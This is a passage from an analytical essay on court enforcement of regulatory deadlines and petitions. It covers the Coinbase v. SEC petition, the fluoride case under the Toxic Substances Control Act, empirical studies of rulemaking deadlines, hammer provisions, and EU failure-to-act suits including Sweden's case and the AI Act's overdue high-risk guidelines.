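On January 13, 2025, the court accepted only the last argument. It reviewed the refusal at "the most deferential end" of the usual standard, but an agency must still give some reasons that a court can assess, and the judges found the SEC's paragraph conclusory. Ambro summed up the agency's higher priorities as "everything else it was doing". The court sent the petition back for a more complete explanation but declined to order a rulemaking. Courts order one only in the "rarest and most compelling" circumstances,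 according to the opinion as quoted in Winston & Strawn's *US Appeals Court Orders the SEC to Revisit Digital Asset Rulemaking*.

Coinbase won less than Massachusetts had, mainly because the securities laws contain nothing like section 202. No statute told the SEC that it "shall" write rules for a new kind of asset once it had formed a judgment, so the court could not require it to answer a particular question. Davis Wright Tremaine's *3rd Circuit Rules for Coinbase* (2025) also notes that the judges agreed with the SEC on many points of substance. Judge Bibas, who was more sympathetic to Coinbase, wrote in a separate opinion that the "old regulations fit poorly with this new technology", but he did not order the SEC to replace them.

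After the Third Circuit sent Coinbase's petition back, the SEC could have refused it again with ten pages of reasons instead of one paragraph, and a court would probably have accepted them. So the legal alert summarized in Today's General Counsel's *In Crypto-Friendly Decision, 3rd Circuit Sends Coinbase Petition Back to SEC* seems to go too far in expecting the ruling to make it much harder for agencies to dismiss industry requests. A longer explanation does have some value to the petitioner, since it commits the agency to facts and positions that others can test.

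The election, rather than the ruling, changed the SEC's policy and gave Coinbase most of what it wanted. President Trump took office a week after the ruling, and the next day the SEC set up a task force to develop a new approach to crypto-assets. In February 2025 it dropped its case against Coinbase. Trump's choice to lead the agency, Paul Atkins, was widely expected to be friendlier to the industry than Gensler. The ruling would have done little for Coinbase if Gensler had stayed and written a better refusal.

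### A trial on fluoride

For some chemicals, Congress gave petitioners a much stronger right. Section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act lets anyone petition the EPA for a rule and gives the agency 90 days to answer. If the EPA refuses or doesn't answer in time, the petitioner has 60 days to sue. Because silence counts as a refusal, the petitioner never has to argue about the TRAC factors.

The court's review is also unusual because, when the petition asks for a new rule, the judge hears witnesses and weighs the evidence afresh, without deferring to the agency, instead of asking whether the EPA's reasons were adequate. The petitioner has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, show it is more likely than not) that the chemical poses an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. Cost is irrelevant at this stage. If the petitioner succeeds, the judge must order the EPA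 to start making a rule.

In November 2016 the environmental group Food & Water Watch and other opponents of fluoridation asked the EPA to ban adding fluoride to drinking water, arguing that it could harm children's developing brains. American towns add fluoride to prevent tooth decay, and federal health officials recommend 0.7 milligrams per liter. The EPA refused in February 2017, and the petitioners sued in the federal trial court in San Francisco.

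Judge Edward Chen held a trial without a jury in June 2020. He then put the case on hold, without ruling, to wait for the National Toxicology Program, a federal body that assesses the hazards of chemicals, to review the research. He held a second trial early in 2024. In its review, published that August, the program concluded with moderate confidence that fluoride exposure above 1.5 milligrams per liter is associated with lower IQ in children, but it could not determine whether 0.7 milligrams per liter has any effect.

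On September 24, 2024, Chen ruled that fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per liter posed an unreasonable risk of lowering children's IQ, though he did not find that it certainly lowered IQ. He relied on a common regulatory safety margin, which requires exposure to stay at least ten times below the level known to be hazardous because some people are more sensitive than others. Even if the hazard began only at 4 milligrams per liter, he wrote, the safe level would be 0.4, and American tap water contained nearly twice that.

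This is a reasonable way to assess a chemical, but the outcome depends heavily on the margin. Without one, 0.7 is well below both the 1.5 in the federal review and the 4 in Chen's example. An agency would normally choose and defend the margin, and a court would defer to the agency. Under section 21, a judge with no scientific staff had to choose between the parties' experts.

Chen left the choice of remedy to the EPA. The plaintiffs had asked for a ban, but he ordered the agency only to start a rulemaking to address the risk, noting that the Act allows measures ranging from a warning label to a ban. Bloomberg Government's *Advocates Ask Court to Uphold Order That EPA Act on Fluoride* (2025) says the EPA had to take "some kind of action". So even the strongest form of review covered only whether there was a risk that required a rule.

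### The appeals court objects to the judge

The EPA appealed on January 17, 2025, three days before President Biden left office. The Trump administration continued the appeal, although its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had long criticized fluoridation. *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case* (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agency made legal arguments, including that the plaintiffs had no standing, and did not defend the safety of fluoride. An agency may want to defeat an order even when its leaders share the plaintiffs' goal, perhaps because the next group to use section 21 will want something else.

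On May 21, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, vacated Chen's decision because of how he had run the case. American judges are supposed to decide the dispute the parties present, on the evidence the parties choose. The appeals court held that Chen should have ruled on the record of the first trial and had abused his discretion by "commandeering the case", according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Order to Regulate Fluoride in Water Overturned on Appeal* (2026). *Appellate Court Rules in Favor of the EPA in Fluoride Matter*, by the Campaign for Dental Health, which supports fluoridation, cites his decision to wait for the toxicology review as one of the faults.

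The decision is narrow. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* stresses that the court did not decide whether fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per liter is an unreasonable risk. The court sent the case back to the trial court, and its opinion does not bind later courts. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Michael Connett, told E&E News that he might ask the Supreme Court to step in (*Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA*). The EPA had begun its own review of fluoride in 2025 under a different law, the Safe Drinking Water Act.

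Chen's wish for better evidence was understandable, because he had to decide a scientific question himself and a major federal review of the same question was on its way. In an ordinary case, a judge who wants more analysis can send the matter back to the agency, but here Chen tried to fill the gap himself. That delayed the case by about four years and led to the plaintiffs losing their victory on appeal. They had asked for $9.5 million in legal fees before that loss, according to Law360's *Food & Water Watch, Inc. et al v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Nine and a half years after the petition, the litigation had produced no rule.

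### Stronger review and slower courts

| | Greenhouse gases | Crypto-assets | Fluoride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | October 1999 | July 2022 | November 2016 |
| Refusal | September 2003 | December 2023 | February 2017 |
| Review by the court | Deferential, except on what the statute means | Very deferential | Evidence weighed afresh at trial |
| Ruling for the petitioner | April 2007 | January 2025 | September 2024 |
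| Time from refusal to ruling | Over 3½ years | 13 months | Over 7½ years |
| What the petitioner won | A new decision, based on the science | A fuller explanation | An order to start a rulemaking |
| What followed | Finding in 2009, repealed in 2026 | New leaders changed the policy | Appeals court vacated the order in 2026 |

The petitioners who got the closest review waited longest for a ruling, partly because that review took more work. The Third Circuit had to decide whether one paragraph was an explanation, while Chen had to hear competing experts on the effects of fluoride on the brain. But the fluoride case took far longer than section 21 required. If Chen had ruled soon after the first trial, as the Ninth Circuit thought he should have, the plaintiffs would have had a ruling about three and a half years after the refusal. The greenhouse gas petitioners waited roughly as long, in a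 case that needed no trial but went through two levels of court.

A trial also gives an appeals court more to find fault with, because the losing side can challenge every decision about evidence and timing. The greenhouse gas ruling depended on the meaning of a few words in the Clean Air Act, which may be why it has lasted longest, though the EPA is now asking the courts to read the Act differently.

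Petitioners cannot choose the kind of review they get, because it depends on the statute. Section 21 applies only to chemicals covered by the Toxic Substances Control Act, and few statutes tie an agency to one scientific question as tightly as section 202 does. Most petitioners are in Coinbase's position, including those who asked the Federal Election Commission for a rule on AI-made campaign ads and were refused in 2024. They can make an agency explain itself, usually within a year or two of the refusal, but an agency that gives sensible reasons in writing will probably win.

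## What studies of many rules show about deadlines

Chromium, cameras and e-cigarettes are only three cases, and people who write about delay tend to pick striking ones. Researchers have also compared hundreds of rules at a time. Much of their evidence concerns deadlines that Congress set rather than court orders, and nearly all of it is harder to interpret than it looks.

### Faster, but not by much

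*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) compared how long agencies took over actions with and without deadlines, using the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of planned and pending rules. Deadlines sped agencies up modestly. The Congressional Research Service puts the average gain at a few months, other things being equal. Some of that gain may come from agencies' greater use of "interim final" rules, which take effect before the public has commented, when they faced a deadline. The comparison's main weakness is that Congress tends to attach deadlines to more important rules. If those rules take longer anyway, the true effect of a deadline is larger than the measured one.

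*Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines* (Lavertu and Yackee, 2012) seems to contradict this. According to *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015), it argued that deadlines increase delay because agencies with a deadline set overoptimistic target dates and then miss them. But both findings can be true, because a study that measures lateness against a target is partly measuring how realistic the target was. For example, an agency with no deadline might plan to finish a rule in 30 months and do so. With a deadline, it might promise the rule in 18 months and take 26. The rule would then arrive four months sooner but eight months late.

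A statute's wording may matter more than its deadline. Researchers who had studied the Interior Department reported in The Regulatory Review that agencies respond much more quickly when Congress expressly orders a rule than when it only allows one, and that a deadline raised the chance of a response further. Their evidence comes from one department, so other agencies may behave differently.

In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, measured how long OSHA took on each of the 58 significant standards it finished between 1981 and 2010. The times ranged from 15 months to 19 years and averaged 93 months. The nine standards with a timetable from Congress or a court averaged 55 months, which implies an average of about 100 months for the other 49.

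That is a much bigger difference than Gersen and O'Connell found, but it rests on only nine standards, and GAO did not separate deadlines set by courts from those set by statute. For at least three of the nine, Congress had also excused OSHA from steps such as taking comments on a proposal. On the other hand, GAO counted from the date OSHA publicly began work, so a standard such as chromium, where a court stepped in after years of delay, still counts as slow.

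### Agencies keep court dates more often

Agencies seem to take a judge's deadline more seriously than one from Congress. Atherley collected 2,684 statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2014 and found that agencies met 47% of them. They met nearly 80% of just under 600 deadlines set by courts.

But these totals cover different mixes of agencies. More than 500 of the court deadlines applied to the EPA and the Interior Department, which were also the best of the large agencies at meeting deadlines from Congress. It is fairer to compare each agency's record on court deadlines with its own record on deadlines from Congress.

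| | Met deadlines set by Congress | Met deadlines set by courts |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies | 47% | Nearly 80% |
| EPA | 64.5% | Nearly 90% |
| Interior Department | 63% | 81% (Fish and Wildlife Service only) |

The gap shrinks from over 30 percentage points to about 25 at the EPA and 18 at Interior. Even these smaller gaps probably overstate the effect of a court order. Congress may choose a date with little idea of how long the work will take, while a court usually hears from the agency first, and the agency itself agreed to many of the court deadlines. The parties can also move those deadlines later. Atherley used the dates that agencies reported, and only the latest entry for each rule, so some deadlines he counted as met may have been extended.

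A high success rate also doesn't show how long people waited before the court stepped in. An agency that ignores a statutory deadline for ten years, loses a suit and then finishes on the day the judge chose still counts as having met the court's deadline.

### The selection problem

Comparing rules that people sued over with rules they didn't can give a badly wrong estimate of what delay suits achieve, because people usually sue when a rule is already slow. Such rules are often slow because they are difficult or because a powerful industry opposes them.

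Lawsuits can appear to delay rules even when they speed them up, if campaigners sue over rules that would take longest anyway. Suppose that six of ten overdue rules are simple and would take three years each, while the other four are contested and would take eight years each without a suit. If a suit always saves two years and campaigners sue over three of the contested rules, those three take six years each. The seven rules without a suit take an average of 3.7 years, so a researcher who compared the two averages would wrongly conclude that suing adds more than two years to a rule.

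Rules with deadlines seem to differ from other rules in ways that could affect how long they take. Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* cites Fraas, a veteran of the White House regulatory review office, who recalled that rules with court deadlines tended to be more complicated than others. *A Race for the Regs*, which used laws passed from 1995 to 2014, found that Congress imposes deadlines more often when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Those rules might have moved quickly even without a deadline, because the president wanted them.

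The bias can also make lawsuits look more effective than they are. If lawyers prefer cases they can win cheaply, they may sue over rules that are nearly finished, and the suit gets credit for work the agency had already done. Something like this happened with backup cameras, where NHTSA had drafted a final rule almost two years before anybody sued.

Statistical controls help only if researchers can measure what made a rule difficult. Comparing a rule's timing with the agency's earlier schedule avoids some of this problem, but those schedules are unreliable. OSHA, for example, had ten target dates for chromium. A better test might compare similar cases that happened to go before stricter and more lenient judges, but there are probably too few delay suits over rules to do this well.

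### What hurrying does to decisions

Some of the most worrying evidence about quality comes from drug approvals. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which aims to finish its reviews by target dates. Since 1997 the target has been ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

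Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) suspected that reviewers were rushing to meet the targets. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), their data covered every "new molecular entity", roughly a drug with a new active ingredient, that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They looked at how the timing of approvals changed after the targets came in, and found that the FDA approved many drugs right before the deadline. They then compared the later safety records of those drugs and other drugs.

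Carpenter said the drugs approved just before a deadline were two to three times as likely to leave the market over safety concerns, and two to seven times as likely to receive a new "black box" warning, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008). The second range is wide, so the size of that effect is quite uncertain. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA rejected Carpenter's conclusion and prepared a rebuttal.

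The selection problem arises here too, because drugs still under review in the final weeks may have raised harder questions from the start. But the comparison included drugs that the FDA took even longer to review. If difficulty explained everything, those drugs should have had at least as many problems. They had fewer, which fits the idea that extra time helps reviewers catch dangers. What this means for rules is less clear. A drug reviewer has to approve or reject a company's application, and pressure can push the decision either way. For example, the FDA cleared a backlog of e-cigarette applications mostly by rejecting them.

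Studies of rules themselves measure quality less directly. According to Porat, Shapiro and Morrall scored about a decade of the EPA's cost-benefit analyses of its rules, giving higher scores to analyses that, for example, discussed all the alternatives. The scores rose with the time the EPA had to prepare a rule and the time the White House had to review it. This shows that agencies write weaker analyses when hurried, though a good rule can still have a weak analysis. McLaughlin and Ellig found that deadlines also shorten the White House review, which may weaken the analysis but would have helped the camera rule.

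The evidence that courts strike down hurried rules more often is weak. Gersen and O'Connell reviewed how judges treat deadlines and found that a deadline can help or hurt an agency in court. Many courts excuse an agency that skipped a required procedure because time was short, and some examine the substance of its rule less closely. In other situations, a deadline makes it easier to challenge the agency and more likely that the agency will lose. Gersen and O'Connell were describing legal doctrine and did not count how often rules survive.

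Two standards that OSHA wrote quickly were later struck down, which is weak evidence that speed is risky. The quickest of the 58 standards in GAO's study, a 1989 update of exposure limits for many substances at once, took 15 months, and a court later threw it out. Congress cancelled OSHA's hurried ergonomics standard. But the chromium rule, which OSHA wrote on a court's timetable, survived almost intact.

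### Who chooses what the agency works on

Critics of deadline suits also complain about what they call "sue and settle". A campaign group sues over a missed deadline, the agency agrees to a new date, and a judge may approve the deal as a consent decree, which the court can enforce. Companies and states affected by the rule may have no part in the talks. If the officials privately wanted the rule, they now have a court order that puts it ahead of their other work. At a U.S. Senate hearing, Senator Mike Rounds said the process "overwhelms regulatory agencies".

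In *Environmental Litigation* (2014), GAO examined the 32 major rules (mostly those with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million) that the EPA issued between May 2008 and June 2013. Nine of them, all under the Clean Air Act, followed settlements of deadline suits. GAO found that the seven settlements involved set dates for the rules but did not dictate their content, and five also let the EPA decide that no rule was needed. The EPA had asked for public comments on every draft settlement and never received more than 19 on any of them.

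The settlements came between ten months and more than 23 years after the statutory deadlines, so the EPA was agreeing to do what Congress had already required. Government policy since 1986 has also restricted settlements that oblige an agency to do something the law leaves to its discretion. Together, these facts are good evidence against the claim that campaigners and officials were secretly writing rules together. However, GAO did not examine smaller rules, and it relied on the EPA to identify which rules had followed settlements.

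GAO's other conclusion, that the suits had only a limited effect on priorities, is less convincing. EPA officials said that suits changed the timing and order of rules but not which rules they issued. Yet by October 2014 the EPA had completed 28 reviews of its standards for toxic air pollutants, 27 of them after deadline suits, and another 57 were overdue. The EPA was putting most of its resources for these reviews into a single settlement from 2011. The officials intended to finish all the reviews eventually, but when an agency is that far behind, what it gets done at all depends largely on the order in which it does the work.

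A deadline can also affect what an agency decides. A paper from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, quotes the EPA explaining why it did not consider plans that states had submitted under the Clean Air Act. The EPA wrote that it could not have reviewed New Mexico's plan and still met the dates in a consent decree. It gave a similar reason for setting aside part of North Dakota's plan. The settlement did not require the EPA to ignore the states' plans, but the agency treated the deadline as a reason to do so.

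Whether this matters depends partly on whether the people who sue choose worse priorities than the agency would. Endangered species provide a good test, because anyone can petition the Fish and Wildlife Service to protect a species, and the law sets time limits for its response. Biber and Brosi, in *Officious Intermeddlers or Citizen Experts?* (2010), compared species listed through petitions and lawsuits with those the agency had picked itself, and found the outsiders' choices at least as deserving of protection. But outsiders may be unusually good at this task, since a biologist can find a rare snail that the agency has overlooked. They would have more trouble judging a hazard that only the companies can see.

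### Deadlines that enforce themselves

Congress can avoid some of these lawsuits with a hammer provision, a set consequence that takes effect if the agency is late. The standard example is a hazardous waste law. The EPA missed the law's original deadline for disposal standards in the 1970s, and Illinois had to sue to get a court-ordered deadline. When Congress amended the law in 1984, it gave the EPA at least 44 deadlines (Mastrodimos, 2023, *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines*) and attached hammer provisions to some of them.

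The EPA had 32 months to decide whether companies could bury certain wastes without harming people or the environment. If it failed to decide, the law would ban burying them. A similar provision gave it 45 months to deal with injecting waste into deep wells. The ban would take effect without a judge, so nobody had to prove that the EPA's delay was unreasonable.

A company that dislikes regulation benefits from every month of delay under an ordinary deadline. But under the 1984 law, a company that relied on burying its waste would lose that option if the EPA did nothing, so it had a reason to supply data and press for a decision.

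The consequence need not be a ban. Under a 1990 law on food labels, the FDA's proposed rules would become final if it did not finish its rules within two years. Another law withheld part of an agency's budget until it issued a rule. The Congressional Research Service concludes that deadlines with such consequences work better than plain deadlines at getting agencies to act, but have drawbacks. It cites a case study in which the agency neglected other duties, left decisions to junior staff and arguably had too little time to settle scientific questions.

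Sylvester (2024), in *Compelling Compliance*, thinks Congress should generally rely on ordinary deadlines, provided that courts enforce them. She wants every court to automatically order an agency to act once it misses a statutory deadline, as some courts already do. An agency has only the powers Congress gives it, she argues, and the deadline is one of the conditions attached to them. She thinks enforcement should appeal both to people who distrust agencies, because it adds control over them, and to people who value agencies, because it gets the public the protection Congress promised.

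She objects to hammers because Congress leaves rules to an agency when Congress lacks the expertise to write them, so a default that Congress writes may be a poor one. The default can also take effect when the agency is late through no fault of its own. If the default is the agency's own proposal, a rushed draft can become law. Congress would also have to agree on the details of the default, which may be impossible when it is badly divided.

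These are fair points, but court enforcement has some of the same faults. A judge's deadline can also produce a rushed rule, and automatic orders can pile up. Sylvester herself cites a case in which campaigners asked a court to order nine EPA rules when it had ordered more than thirty others the year before. Somebody with standing also has to sue, and she accepts that this rules out some cases. Atherley suggests letting Congress or an independent office bring such suits, which would help, but the public would still be unprotected while the case went on.

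The choice probably depends on whether Congress can write a tolerable default. A ban on burying untested waste is simple and safe, but expensive. A default for a rule that has to balance many technical risks would be much harder to write, so Sylvester's approach looks better for those rules. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, objects that the debate concentrates on punishing late agencies, and proposes rewarding those that finish on time.

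A hammer also has little effect if nobody enforces the default. The 2022 law on synthetic nicotine worked much like a hammer, but shops kept selling unapproved products.

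## The European Union: hormone-disrupting chemicals and the AI Act

EU lawmakers, like American ones, often leave the details of a law to an executive body. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, adopt the law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then fills in the details, sometimes by a fixed date. If the Commission misses the date, the EU treaty allows a lawsuit called an action for failure to act. This is narrower than an American delay suit because private parties can rarely use it to obtain a general rule, and the court can declare the Commission in breach but cannot set a new deadline.

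In 2015 Sweden won a court case against the European Commission for missing a deadline to set criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. In February 2026 the Commission missed a similar deadline under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and nobody appears to have sued.

### How the action works

Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states and EU institutions sue an institution or agency that has failed to act in breach of EU law. They don't have to show an injury, so they avoid the standing problems that American plaintiffs face. The procedure has fixed steps:

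1. The applicant formally calls on the institution to act, making clear which measure it wants.
2. The institution has two months to "define its position".
3. If it has not done so, the applicant has another two months to go to court.
4. If the applicant wins, the court declares the failure unlawful, and Article 266 obliges the institution to take the measures needed to comply.

An institution can define its position by adopting the measure or, in most cases, by clearly refusing to do so. After a refusal, the applicant must generally use a different procedure and ask the court to annul the refusal, much as American petitioners challenge a denial. A reply that only promises more work does not define the institution's position, so the applicant can still sue for failure to act.

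The court cannot write the missing measure, choose a date or fine the institution. If the institution still does nothing, the applicant can bring a new action or, if the delay has cost it money, claim damages. If the institution acts while the case is pending, the court normally closes the case without deciding it.

The duty also has to be specific. In a case decided in 1985, the European Parliament complained that the Council had failed to introduce a common transport policy. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, found that obligation too vague to enforce, but it found the Council in breach for not opening up international transport services by the treaty's deadline. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2004 in *Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*.

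Private applicants have a much harder time. A person or company can complain only that an institution failed to address to them an act "other than a recommendation or an opinion". The Court of Justice has relaxed this a little by letting them also demand an act addressed to somebody else, if it would affect them directly and individually. General rules seldom single anyone out in that way. The union that sued OSHA over chromium would probably have been unable to sue in the EU courts and would have had to persuade a government to sue instead.

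### Sweden's case

Biocides are products such as disinfectants, insect repellents and wood preservatives. In 2012 the EU adopted a regulation that, in principle, bars approval of active substances that are endocrine disruptors, meaning they can cause harm by interfering with the body's hormones. The regulation required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria for identifying these substances by December 13, 2013. The Commission had to do this through a delegated act, a binding measure that the Parliament or the Council can veto.

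The regulation also included a stopgap. Until the Commission adopted the criteria, regulators had to treat a substance as an endocrine disruptor if it was suspected of causing both cancer and reproductive harm. This worked a little like a hammer provision, because it took effect without the Commission acting. But a chemical can disrupt hormones without meeting that test, so the stopgap was a poor substitute for the criteria and put little pressure on the Commission to finish them.

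The Commission had published draft criteria, which critics attacked in the summer of 2013 as unscientific and as a threat to trade within the EU. Sweden expressed concern in October, and the Commission replied in February 2014 that it would hold a public consultation and carry out an impact assessment, a study of the effects of the different options. According to HCWH Europe's *European Commission 'Breached Law' on EDCs Criteria Definition Delay* (2015), lobbying by industry and pesticide groups had pushed the Commission into the assessment. HCWH Europe campaigned for strict criteria, so it was not neutral, but the order of events fits its account.

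Sweden then formally called on the Commission to act. In May 2014 the Commission answered that the work was still under way, and on July 4 Sweden sued in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. The Council of the European Union's *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016), a note by the Council's lawyers, lists Sweden's supporters in the case: France, Denmark, the Netherlands, Finland, the Parliament and the Council. The Parliament and the Council, which had written the deadline, were therefore both telling the court that it was binding.

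### Why an impact assessment was no excuse

The General Court of the European Union ruled for Sweden on December 16, 2015. It first rejected the Commission's claim to have already defined its position, because saying that work was continuing did not end the failure to act. The Commission also wanted to treat the deadline as a non-binding target, but the court's press release, *Judgment in Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2015), describes the duty as "clear, precise and unconditional". The judges saw no need to interpret such plain words in light of their purpose or context. They also noted that lawmakers had never moved the date and that the Commission had never asked them to.

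The Commission said it needed the impact assessment to compare possible criteria. The court answered that the regulation did not require one, and that even if the Commission had been obliged to do one, it would have had to finish it before the deadline.

The judges had another reason to distrust the Commission's wish to study the effects on trade. Lawmakers had already weighed free trade in biocides against health and the environment when they wrote the regulation. The Commission could not reopen that choice while filling in the details, so criticism of its draft did not excuse its delay either.

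The court was right about the deadline, though an impact assessment was a reasonable idea. The Commission could have drawn the criteria in several ways, and knowing how many products each version would remove from the market was useful. But the Commission had almost nineteen months from the regulation's adoption to the deadline. If it needed longer, it could have proposed a new date to the Parliament and the Council, which would then have had to defend the delay in public.

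The General Court treated a missed deadline as a breach in itself, much as the Tenth Circuit does, but it could offer only a weaker remedy. It did not weigh how difficult the science was or what else the Commission had to do, both of which an American court applying the TRAC factors would probably have considered.

### Two and a half years from judgment to application

On the day of the judgment, a Commission representative defended the delay by calling endocrine disruptors "a highly complex issue", according to the Food Packaging Forum. The Parliament debated the Commission's compliance in February 2016. The Commission completed the impact assessment anyway and published two sets of draft criteria in June 2016, one for biocides and one for pesticides. A separate law had required the pesticide draft by December 14, 2013.

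| Step | Biocides | Pesticides |
|---|---|---|
| Original deadline | December 13, 2013 | December 14, 2013, for a draft |
| Sweden sues | July 4, 2014 | – |
| Judgment | December 16, 2015 | – |
| Draft criteria | June 2016 | June 2016 |
| Commission adopts the criteria | September 4, 2017 | April 19, 2018 |
| Criteria start to apply | June 7, 2018 | Autumn 2018 |

The pesticide criteria took longer because the Parliament blocked a draft. The Commission had added an exemption for pesticides that work by disrupting the pest's hormones, such as chemicals that stop insects from molting. On October 4, 2017, the Parliament objected by 389 votes to 235, arguing that the Commission had no power to exempt substances that lawmakers had meant to restrict. The Commission removed the exemption and adopted the criteria the following spring.

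People also disagreed about how much proof the criteria should demand. Under the adopted version, a regulator must find that a substance causes harm, that it acts on the hormone system, and that the harm results from that action. The Endocrine Society, an association of hormone researchers, complained that the drafts demanded so much proof that few chemicals would qualify. Pesticide makers complained that the criteria were too broad because they ignored how strong a dose was needed to cause harm. The researchers' concern seems more serious in practice, since scientists often have good evidence of harm long before they can explain the mechanism. Since 2023, EU rules on labelling chemicals have had an additional category for suspected endocrine disruptors.

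Roger (2016), in *Endocrine Disrupting Chemical Wars*, saw the ruling as a warning that strong private opposition does not entitle the Commission to tamper with the level of protection lawmakers have chosen. She thought the criteria the Commission had produced by then showed that it had not learned this. Sweden's victory could do little to improve the criteria, because the court had decided only that the Commission had to adopt some. The Parliament's veto, rather than the judgment, changed their content.

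The suit probably saved a little time. HCWH Europe had expected the impact assessment to delay decisions until early 2017, and the drafts appeared about half a year before that. The Commission may have hurried them because of the judgment. It then took another fifteen months to adopt the biocide criteria, and no court had set a deadline to prevent that delay. OSHA, working to a court's timetable, wrote its whole chromium rule in less than three years.

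### The guidelines due in February 2026

The heaviest duties in the AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment or credit scoring, and others because they are part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Companies have to judge for themselves whether a system qualifies, and the line is often unclear. Article 6(5) therefore required the Commission to publish guidelines with a comprehensive list of examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission "shall" provide them "no later than 2 February 2026", according to the wording quoted in Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines* (2026).

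A week before the deadline, Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, signaled a delay. She said the guidance needed to provide legal certainty, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Officials also wanted more time to work through a lot of feedback from companies and others, Digital Watch reported in *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026). Sweden's case suggests that neither reason would excuse missing a clear deadline. The General Court refused to accept criticism of a draft as an excuse. It also refused to accept the wish for an impact assessment, which is much like a wish for better guidance.

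The Commission also had less reason to hurry by then. In November 2025 it had proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. If lawmakers agreed, companies would not need the guidelines for at least another year.

The Commission published a draft for consultation on May 19, 2026, three and a half months late (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, 2026). Even the draft is useful because, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026), it warns companies that a general clause banning high-risk uses will not keep a system out of the high-risk category if their marketing or examples point to such uses. The final text was still pending when Paul Weiss wrote, after July 24, and it seems not to have appeared by late November.

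No member state or EU institution appears to have begun proceedings. In November, campaigners were still pressing EU leaders to enforce the Act fully, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), but campaigners cannot bring this kind of case. The governments and institutions that can bring one were mostly working on changing the Act.

### What the 2026 amendment moved

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026. It took effect on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

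| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines on which systems are high-risk | February 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Commission template for plans to monitor systems after sale | February 2, 2026, in a binding act | September 2, 2027, in guidance |
| Commission guidelines on overlaps with product safety laws | None | August 1, 2027 |
| Companies' duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
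| Companies' duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Commission's guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk are still legally overdue, because lawmakers left Article 6(5) unchanged and expressly excluded it from the postponement. The new date of August 1, 2027 applies to narrower guidelines on how a company that already follows a product safety law can avoid doing the same work twice. Heuking's *AI Omnibus 2026* (2026) describes it as a date for guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements, which could be misread as giving the Commission until then to finish the overdue ones.

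Lawmakers said they moved the companies' dates mainly because many countries had been slow to set up authorities to enforce the Act and because the technical standards and guidance for companies were late. In 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

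So the missing guidance, some of which the Commission itself owed, became a reason to postpone companies' duties. A hammer provision does nearly the opposite, since it can give companies a reason to help the regulator finish on time. Under the AI Act, a company that dislikes the high-risk duties has gained sixteen months because others were late. The lawmakers' reasoning was not unfair to companies, which would otherwise have had to prove compliance without knowing what counted as proof. But under that reasoning, one missed deadline can easily lead to another.

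Lawmakers did close off part of that route for the future. The Commission had wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, but the final regulation sets fixed dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready.

The postponement will also have effects after 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, and the exemption covers other units of the same model. The extra sixteen months therefore let companies bring more systems to market under the old rules. Developers update most AI products often, so many will lose the exemption quickly, but a company could leave an old system unchanged to keep it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

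### If somebody had sued in February

If a government had called on the Commission to act on February 3, 2026, the day after the deadline, the Commission would have had until April 3 to define its position. The government would then have had until about June 3 to sue. In Sweden's case, the General Court took seventeen and a half months to rule, and the Commission took another twenty and a half months to adopt the criteria for biocides.

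| Step | Sweden's case | AI guidelines at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | December 13, 2013 | February 2, 2026 |
| Suit | July 4, 2014 | April to June 2026 |
| Judgment | December 16, 2015 | September to November 2027 |
| Commission adopts the measure | September 4, 2017 | June to August 2029 |

On this timetable, the ruling would come more than a year after August 2026, when the high-risk duties were originally due to start, and weeks before the new date of December 2027. The General Court had even given Sweden's case priority and ruled a month after the hearing. A government could request the court's expedited procedure, which might save several months, but probably not enough to get a ruling before the original start date.

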